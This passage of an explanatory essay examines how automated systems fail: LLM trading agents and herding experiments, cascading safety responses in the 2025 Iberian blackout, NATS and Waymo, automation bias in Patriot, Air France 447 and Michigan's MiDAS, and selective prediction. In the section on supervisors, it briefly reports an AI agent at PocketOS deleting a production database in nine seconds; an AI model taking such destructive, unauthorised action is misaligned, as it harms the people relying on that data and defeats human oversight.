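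Kohli tested something close to this by making the agents' views falsely pessimistic for five days. When the error affected all providers, the market fell by about 1.2%, and the result was almost the same with ten equal providers as with one dominant provider. When the error affected only one provider, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider was dominant, but by only 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers.

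The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. Using several providers limits the harm when one of them fails, but doesn't help much when they all receive the same false report or when every client's risk rule triggers a sale. Varying the risk rules seems useful in either case. When all providers had false information, the fall was 0.64% with the combined measures and 1.22% without them.

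Neither simulation can predict the size of a real crash. Both omit traders who would anticipate the agents' behavior and could reduce the losses by buying early or increase them by selling first. The reduction in tail losses that Kohli found stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions, but all 14 used the same basic model.

### Agents that ignore the crowd

LLM traders may also be less likely than people to copy each other. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see earlier trades and the current price. They herd when they ignore their own clue to follow the majority.

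Hansen and Lee tested four LLMs from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models followed their own clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The LLMs never herded, because when they ignored their clues, in up to 9% of decisions, they traded against the majority.

The models were partly wrong to act independently, because other people's trades can contain useful information. Suppose two traders buy, raising the price to about 84. A third trader who then gets a favorable clue should value the asset at about 93 and buy. A model that ignores the earlier trades will value it at 70 and sell. Hansen and Lee found that the models' written reasoning ignored the earlier trades in nearly two-thirds of cases.

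In one version of the experiment, the price adjusted slowly to trades, and following the crowd would have been the best choice in more than a third of decisions, but the LLMs still didn't do it. When the researchers told them when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Models given only a general instruction to act as professional traders and maximize profit behaved much as before. But a firm that trains its agents to earn more might also teach them to herd.

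Agents that rarely herd can still make the same errors. Each trader in this experiment received a separate clue, but in a real market, thousands of agents may read the same news and make the same wrong decision without looking at each other's trades. Hansen and Lee say they did not study the risk from many traders using the same model.

In one variation of the experiment, red marked the good clue and green marked the bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, even though its instructions explained the colors. If many firms had used that model, its copies would all have traded in the wrong direction without any herding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, handled the reversed colors correctly, so mixing the two would have helped in this case.

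Central banks are now studying what happens when such agents share a market. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility if they all respond to similar prompts in the same way, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). The Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, on a simulated market to compare LLM asset managers with ones that follow fixed rules.

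BIS's *Project Logos* aims to find out how LLM agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to limits over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. The project could help fill the gap between Ross and colleagues' LLM traders, which had only one asset to trade, and Kohli's rule-based agents, which had 20. As of June 4, 2026, it was still in progress, and its public description included no results.

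## Safety responses that spread a failure

The risk rules in Kohli's simulation protected each client by selling shares, but they deepened the market's fall when many agents sold at once. Machines can also protect themselves by disconnecting, stopping or requesting human help. Any of these is usually sensible for a single machine because the rest of the system can take over its work, but if many machines do it at once, there may be nothing left to take over their work.

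### Spare capacity and queues

Suppose ten pumps supply a town. Each is delivering 80 liters a second and can deliver up to 100. Above that, a cut-out switches the pump off to protect its motor. If one pump breaks, the other nine deliver about 89 liters a second each. If two break, the other eight deliver exactly 100. If a third breaks, the remaining seven would need to deliver about 114 each, so all seven cut-outs trip, as designed, and the town has no water. Cutting the town's demand by an eighth would have kept the seven pumps running.

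Asking for help can fail in a similar way. A help desk that clears 100 requests a minute and receives 500 falls behind by 400 each minute. After ten minutes, 4,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 minutes. If requests then drop to 50 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 50 a minute and takes another 80 minutes to clear.

Delays grow even before the desk reaches its limit. In the standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and random handling times, a request takes an average of 1/(100 − *a*) minutes, where *a* is the number arriving each minute. That is about one second at 50 requests a minute, six seconds at 90 and a full minute at 99. A desk that answers almost instantly on a normal day may therefore have little spare capacity.

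Each pump and caller in these examples correctly detects its own condition, but its response is based on the mistaken assumption that the rest of the system will have spare capacity. A trading halt can cause similar trouble if investors rush to sell before it begins.

### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

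Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing it that day, which helped hold the voltage down.

The first problem was that power on the grid twice began to swing back and forth between 12:03 and 12:22. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines. This left less power on each line, and lightly loaded high-voltage lines push the voltage up. Spanish operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

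Large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) in the 48 seconds after 12:32:00. These plants ran at a "fixed power factor", so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the useful power they produced, regardless of the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that, at a power factor of 0.98, the cut reduced their absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars. The voltage rose, and protective relays began to disconnect plants.

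| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last connection to France, a direct-current line, fails |

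The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars. Disconnecting them protected equipment from high voltage, but it also removed more absorption than the earlier 500 MW reduction had, so the voltage rose further elsewhere on the grid. A second disconnection followed 19 seconds later, and a third about a second after that. The three disconnections together removed about 2,000 MW, only 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Digital Substation reports Spain lost in the collapse.

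The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV) just before the transformer tripped, below the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. Albustami and Taha point out that relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the main grid looks normal.

Automatic schemes in both countries then cut off customers. The schemes were designed for shortages of generation, which lower the grid's frequency. The panel found that they worked correctly but could not stop a collapse that began with high voltage. Cutting off customers can raise the voltage further, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

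The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Adding heavy spinning generators, which help steady the frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

### Which assumptions were wrong

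The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), said its daily planning always assumed that every plant met its legal obligations. But the panel found that several large conventional plants had reached their required reactive output less often than the legal minimum of 75% of the time. They faced no financial penalty.

Even full compliance would have left gaps, because the rule let a plant miss its target a quarter of the time. If ten plants each hit their targets 75% of the time, independently, all ten would do so at once only 6% of the time. Anyone who planned on all ten would be far too confident. The operators also had no live measure of the difference between the reactive power they needed and what the plants were supplying, according to pv magazine.

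Another assumption was that people would have time to act. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, which the panel concluded was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

The safety margin was also thin, at most 5 kV. Spanish rules allowed the main grid to reach 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants had relays set to trip below the required voltage, and some tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The Spanish government's inquiry called some disconnections "apparently improper" (Enlit), so part of the cascade came from faulty settings rather than from correct protective responses that were harmful in combination.

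The panel blamed a combination of factors and explained them without invoking overconfidence. The relays compared a voltage with a setting and did not estimate probabilities. Overconfidence better describes the planners, who overestimated how dependable the plants' support and the operators' speed were.

### The dispute between Red Eléctrica and the generators

The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the two sides still disagree about it. Red Eléctrica says it planned correctly, based on rules that others broke. Marina Serrano, president of the electricity companies' association Aelec, blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning generators that help control voltage. She also said the company had failed to correct a known weakness despite repeated warnings (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas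 insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)).

EPRI, a US research institute, provides some support for this in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). It found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for April 28 was the lowest of 2025. One generator had dropped out the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace the software that checks whether the grid is still secure. Two of the generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, which EPRI says doesn't assign blame.

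Each side's criticism of the other could be correct, and the panel's findings don't clear either side. Scheduling fewer voltage-controlling plants increases the harm done when one of them falls short.

In April 2026, Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, also opened proceedings over Red Eléctrica's role in the blackout and 19 cases against power plants (Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026)). It has since opened more. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

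In early December 2026 the CNMC was preparing its first fines, for minor infringements that carry a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company, are two of the three companies facing cases in the most serious category.

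### One flight plan and two identical computers

On August 28, 2023, a single flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, had a primary system and a backup for this work. The regulator, the UK Civil Aviation Authority, commissioned the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*.

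The flight plan was valid, but two points on its route, thousands of miles apart, had the same name. The software mistook one for the other when working out which part of the route crossed UK airspace. It could not process the result, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers false information. The backup took over, ran the same logic on the same plan, and shut down too.

A backup of this kind protects well against broken equipment, because two computers rarely break down on the same day, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in a program that both run. The second computer therefore didn't help with this flight plan.

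Staff had to process flight plans by hand, which is far slower, so NATS restricted the number of flights. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* estimates that 700,000 passengers were affected, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled and 95,000 who were delayed by more than three hours. Repairs were also slow. A senior engineer working remotely had trouble logging in because the failed system could not easily verify the password (Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024)).

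Not guessing the route was the safe choice, because a wrong one could have misled a controller about where an aircraft was going. But the software stopped processing every plan. Setting aside the one plan for a person to check and carrying on with the others might have limited the problem to a single flight. Shutting down completely makes sense only if one unreadable plan is strong evidence that the software can't be trusted with any plan. Cloudflare's newer proxy also stopped entirely over one bad input when an oversized file crashed it.

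### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes what happened to the company's cars. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But a car sometimes asks Waymo's staff to confirm its choice first, which is a simple form of abstention.

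Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out on the day of the San Francisco power outage. So many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to existing congestion. Videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025)). Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over.

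Caution rather than overconfidence caused this trouble. Each Waymo car would wait for help even when it might have crossed safely alone, and many stayed still when they should have moved. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in the same city had made the opposite error.

A rule for when to ask staff should account for how long they will take to answer. Suppose they normally reply in five seconds, but a backlog means they now take ten minutes. If the harm of waiting is proportional to the delay, asking now does 120 times as much harm, so the minimum chance of a mistake that justifies asking is also 120 times as high. The harm probably grows faster than the delay, because a stopped car blocks others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system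 that treats each car as independent.

Waymo had set its confirmation rules during its early deployment and said it was adjusting them to suit the size of its service. It was also giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should help, because a car at one dark light can't detect whether thousands of others are dark too. But it also increases the risk that cars will cross when they shouldn't. Waymo's account doesn't say how many requests the cars made or how many cars got stuck, so the 7,000 successful crossings don't show how often caution was justified.

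### Perrow's argument and the replies

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who developed the idea of tight coupling, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices can create new kinds of accident. One of his examples was the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a metal plate that its designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

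Perrow reasoned that every added device can interact with the parts already there. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh part adds ten more. Most pairs never affect each other, but designers can't check every combination, especially when three or more parts are involved. People may also use the extra safety to take more risk, as when ships with radar travel faster in fog.

This doesn't show that safety devices do more harm than good overall. Airliners have gained many such devices over the decades and become much safer. The argument applies most strongly to devices that act automatically and affect neighboring equipment, such as overvoltage relays.

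Perrow also thought that organizations could not manage such systems well. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can use their own judgment, while tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures, and he doubted that one organization could do both. Researchers, at first mostly at Berkeley, replied by studying organizations that seemed to do both, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *Organizing for Reliability* quotes a description of these "high-reliability organizations" as having different authority structures for normal, busy and emergency periods. At their best, they did risky work under time pressure with almost no errors.

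Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, finds problems in both positions. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) objects that the debate uses narrow definitions and confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause harm. A relay that always trips at its set voltage is reliable, but it can still help cause a national blackout. The NATS software was unreliable that day, but its shutdown was intended to keep aircraft safe.

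Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The UK failure partly supports this view, since skilled controllers kept aircraft apart but could not make up for the lost software. Leveson told Control, an engineering magazine, that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of how the parts interact. She wants engineers to rely less on redundancy and to treat safety as a problem of control. For Spain's grid, this would mean asking whether anyone had the information and the time to keep the voltage at each relay below its trip setting.

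Albustami and Taha have built a tool that calculates whether the next disconnection, drop in output or switching action would push the voltage at any relay past its limit before the grid's controls could respond. They tested it on four standard model grids and on a larger simulated grid that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. In these tests, it flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the time the relays take to act, and it never classified a plant as safe that then tripped in that time.

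These results count against Perrow's view that such accidents are nearly inevitable, although the researchers designed the tool after the blackout, when they knew what to look for. A warning would also help only if the grid could respond within seconds. That would require more fast automatic controls, which could interact with the existing ones in unplanned ways.

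## Why human supervisors often fail to stop it

In the last 38 seconds before the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators could connect more reactors only by hand, and they ran out of time. Many automated systems have a human supervisor who is supposed to step in when the software goes wrong. Supervisors fail mainly because the system acts faster than they can follow, they trust it too much, its alerts are too many or too unclear, or they lack the skill or authority to intervene. Accidents usually involve more than one of these problems.

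### Too little time

Engineers say a person is "in the loop" if the system needs approval for each action, and "on the loop" if it acts by itself unless the person stops it. Approving each action is impossible at high volume. If someone at Knight had spent 30 seconds checking each of the 4 million trades, the job would have taken nearly 17 years of eight-hour working days.

A person on the loop can supervise a much faster system, but if they hesitate, the action goes ahead. The AI agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds. In that time, even an expert watching the screen would have had to notice the command, understand that it would affect live data and find a way to stop it.

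### Automation bias

People who have enough time may still accept a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when someone follows the system's bad advice. People can make errors of omission simply by not looking. When Tesla's then president tested the company's Autopilot, he became so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with e-mails and calls.

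In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University describe their experiment on errors of commission with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked with no AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and gave ratings from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

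When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that without AI they gave emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4. A 100% loss would mean equal average ratings for both groups, and a 120% loss would put emergencies 0.6 points below other patients.

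Participants had handled some of these cases easily without AI, so they knew enough to spot the errors. The highlighted data barely helped, even when it contradicted the prediction. Participants seem to have been unable to tell good predictions from bad ones, and the prediction changed how they read everything else. Morey and colleagues don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the software.

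Most of the participants were students, and no real patient depended on their ratings, so the exact percentages may not apply to an experienced ward team. Only twelve participants were licensed nurses, too few to show whether the percentages would hold for experienced staff. The pressures of a real ward could also make the bias worse. AHRQ, a US government health research agency, warns that people are especially likely to over-rely on automation when they are short of time or have a heavy workload.

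Nurses' average performance can improve even if they do much worse when the system is wrong. If the predictions are very accurate nine times in ten and very misleading otherwise, the midpoints of the two ranges, a 60% gain with accurate predictions and a 108% loss with misleading ones, give an average improvement of 43%. A hospital that measured only the average would have good reason to buy the system, but it would be wrong to count on its nurses to catch the system's mistakes.

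People can also misjudge how much an AI tool is helping them. In a 2025 experiment by the AI evaluation group METR, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they had access to AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The misjudgment is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions when deciding how closely to supervise a system.

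### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense system can operate with a human in the loop or on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies a threat and waits for an operator to authorize the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired on it.

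The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot's criteria for such missiles were much too broad. They covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered the battery's coded signal, had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had little information about other air traffic.

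The Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement and their training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before any launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 instead. The precaution had given the officer time to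 decide, but the officer either didn't know or didn't remember that the "ready" order would also cause a launch.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense department, criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation, the identification equipment and the poor links between air defense systems. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

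A system can seem more trustworthy than it is, depending on how its errors are counted. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in only 11 engagements, a rate of 18% that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Counted per sortie, the rate was about one in 20,000, which makes the system look very reliable. A crew about to fire needs to know the 18%, because it is the chance that a target is a friend once the system has called it an enemy. Even the 18% combines classifications with different records. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but the crew had no wartime record of success to justify trusting that classification.

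Neither inquiry's summary mentions a stated probability, so the overconfidence lay in the broad criteria and in the instruction to trust them. Hawley had set out the dangers in a 1992 paper, but Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made the Army complacent, and it cut training and used less experienced crews. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. The general who asked for Hawley's later investigation described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

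Giving people more control doesn't necessarily prevent such mistakes. The US Navy's similar Aegis system leaves more of the work to sailors, whose training stresses that the equipment can be wrong. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the USS Vincennes used Aegis to shoot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board. Trusting the software would have saved the airliner because, according to Kahn and colleagues, it had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

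### Unclear alerts and missing skills: Air France 447

An alert is useful only if people believe it and know what to do. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of dangerous events and gives a false alarm on 2% of normal readings. If one reading in a thousand is dangerous, about 95% of its alarms will be false. People who ignore every alarm will nearly always be right, but they will also miss the real dangers. Knight Capital's staff received 97 warning e-mails before the market opened and acted on none of them.

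On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The computers detected that the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer built-in protections. The automation stopped relying on bad data and handed over to the pilots, which MCAS never did, so it was not overconfident. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

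The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most. According to the final report by BEA, France's air accident investigator, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It left its safe flight limits within a minute of the handover and then stalled, but neither copilot ever identified the stall. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit after about a minute and a half.

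The crew received no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The stall warning sounded, at one point continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA suggests several possible reasons, including two brief warnings at the start that may have seemed false, the lack of visual confirmation, and the pilots' limited experience of stall warnings in training.

The warning then became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Anyone interpreting the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

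The copilots had also never practiced flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Such practice was rare because automation did nearly all of the flying in cruise. It returned control to the startled copilots when flying was hardest.

The safety assessment had classed the loss of airspeed readings as "major", on the assumption that pilots would keep control, diagnose the problem quickly and follow the procedure. BEA found that these assumptions did not hold in the accident. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS, so pilots' responses were a weak point both when the automation kept acting on bad data and when it disconnected.

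DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court found both companies guilty of corporate manslaughter in May 2026, reversing their 2023 acquittal. The court held them "solely and entirely responsible", but BEA's list of causes includes the pilots' control inputs as well as their training and the cockpit design. Both companies said they would appeal.

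### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan removed human supervisors from many decisions about unemployment fraud. From October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to find people guilty of benefit fraud and set their penalties. Until August 2015, many of these findings took effect without anyone checking them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan Dems say they'll tackle fraud scandal at unemployment agency*.

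Staff were involved in many of the roughly 53,600 fraud cases in this period. The state first reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93% (Associated Press, January 2017).

A second group of about 28,000 cases began with a computer flag but later involved staff and contact with the claimant. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 47.5% for the cases reviewed by that May, while the Associated Press (2017) puts it at about 44%. Findings were therefore wrong about half as often when people had some part in them. An error rate of nearly half is still very high, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that even weak human involvement prevented many mistakes.

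By August 2017 Michigan had reviewed more than 62,000 cases of people who had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that one cause of false fraud findings was a rule that spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks, correctly reporting no income. The rule assigns $500 to each week, so the person seems to have hidden seven weeks of pay.

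A caseworker who made this mistake might wrong a few dozen people before a colleague or claimant pointed it out. MiDAS decided more than 22,000 cases on its own in 22 months, and it also searched claims going back to 2007. Reviewing a few cases would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 93% of findings are wrong, a random sample of ten has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of containing fewer than five wrong ones. Removing case review took away each claimant's protection and the state's best way of learning that the rule was bad.

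The penalties made the implied confidence especially unreasonable. Michigan charged penalties of up to 400% of the disputed amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000, including repayment. If a correct finding is worth the $1,000 it recovers and a wrong one does $5,000 of harm, the state should have been at least 83% sure before acting. About 7% of the reviewed automatic findings were correct.

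Michigan stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit, and the agreement made its later reforms binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Employees now investigate and decide each case.

Having humans make the decisions doesn't protect anyone if they take only the computer's output seriously as evidence. In Britain, the Post Office's accounting software showed shortfalls that didn't exist, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted. Kahn and colleagues treat this as automation bias, because the people responsible found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty.

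### What makes supervision work

Supervisors need time to act, and some systems allow much more of it than others. Michigan could have waited days for a caseworker with little harm. Patriot crews had little time to decide whether to fire at ballistic missiles. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, and Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war because approval would often have come too late. Requiring human approval therefore does the least harm for decisions like Michigan's, which can wait while a person checks them.

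Supervisors also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a person working alone is wrong in 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.5% of cases. If the person accepts 80% of the system's errors, 4% of cases will go wrong, which is only slightly better than the 5% without a supervisor. The British inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly. In a hospital, nurses could record their own rating before seeing the prediction, although the Ohio State experiment didn't test this.

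Supervisors also need practice at disagreeing with the system. Hawley criticizes the Army's earlier training as rote drills and wants crews to work through difficult cases that teach them when the software is likely to fail. The Army now teaches crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He doubts that anyone can stay alert for long periods when nothing happens.

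Planted errors can provide some of this practice. If a system makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions and a supervisor checks 50 a day, a real mistake will come up about once in 200 working days. Adding one harmless test error a week gives the supervisor 40 chances to practice in that time. The tests also measure how often the supervisor catches errors, which the system's owner would otherwise have to assume. If the supervisor catches 30 of the 40, the owner should plan for about a quarter of real errors to get through, or more if the real ones are harder to spot.

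## Getting a system to withhold doubtful decisions

A supervisor who can check only 50 decisions a day will catch more errors if those 50 are the ones most likely to be wrong. In selective prediction, the system ranks its decisions by confidence, acts on those above a threshold, and passes the rest to a person or leaves them undecided. This works only if wrong decisions tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

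### Error against the share decided

Coverage is the share of cases a system decides, and risk is the error rate among those decisions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

Suppose two systems each get 80 of 100 cases right, and each assigns high confidence to 40 cases, medium confidence to 30 and low confidence to 30. System A is right in 39, 26 and 15 of these, respectively. System B is right in 32, 24 and 24, which is 80% at each confidence level.

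| Cases decided | Share decided | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 40% | 2.5% | 20% |
| High and medium | 70% | 7% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 20% |

If an error loses ten times as much as a correct decision gains, system A gains 29 units by deciding only its high-confidence cases and loses 120 by deciding all of them. System B loses at every confidence threshold. Recalibrating B would correctly give all its decisions 80% confidence, so any threshold would accept all of them or none.

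In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with an ideal one that ranks every correct decision above every wrong one. If 80% of its decisions are correct overall, the ideal system makes no errors when it decides only the top-ranked 80% of cases, and has an 11% error rate when it decides 90%. Rabanser and Papernot trace real systems' shortfall to five sources: inherently unpredictable cases, a weak model, a poor ranking, too little data, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Recalibration that keeps cases in the same order does little to improve the ranking.

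A fair comparison of two systems requires the same coverage, which is the share of questions a system answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions it is most confident about.

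### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to recalibrate a classifier. It needs cases with known answers that the developer didn't use for training. The developer divides the model's raw scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into percentages, and picks the *T* that makes the percentages fit the known answers best. If there are two possible answers and their raw scores differ by 4, the model's confidence in the higher-scoring answer is 98% before scaling. A temperature of 2 halves the difference and lowers the confidence to 88%.

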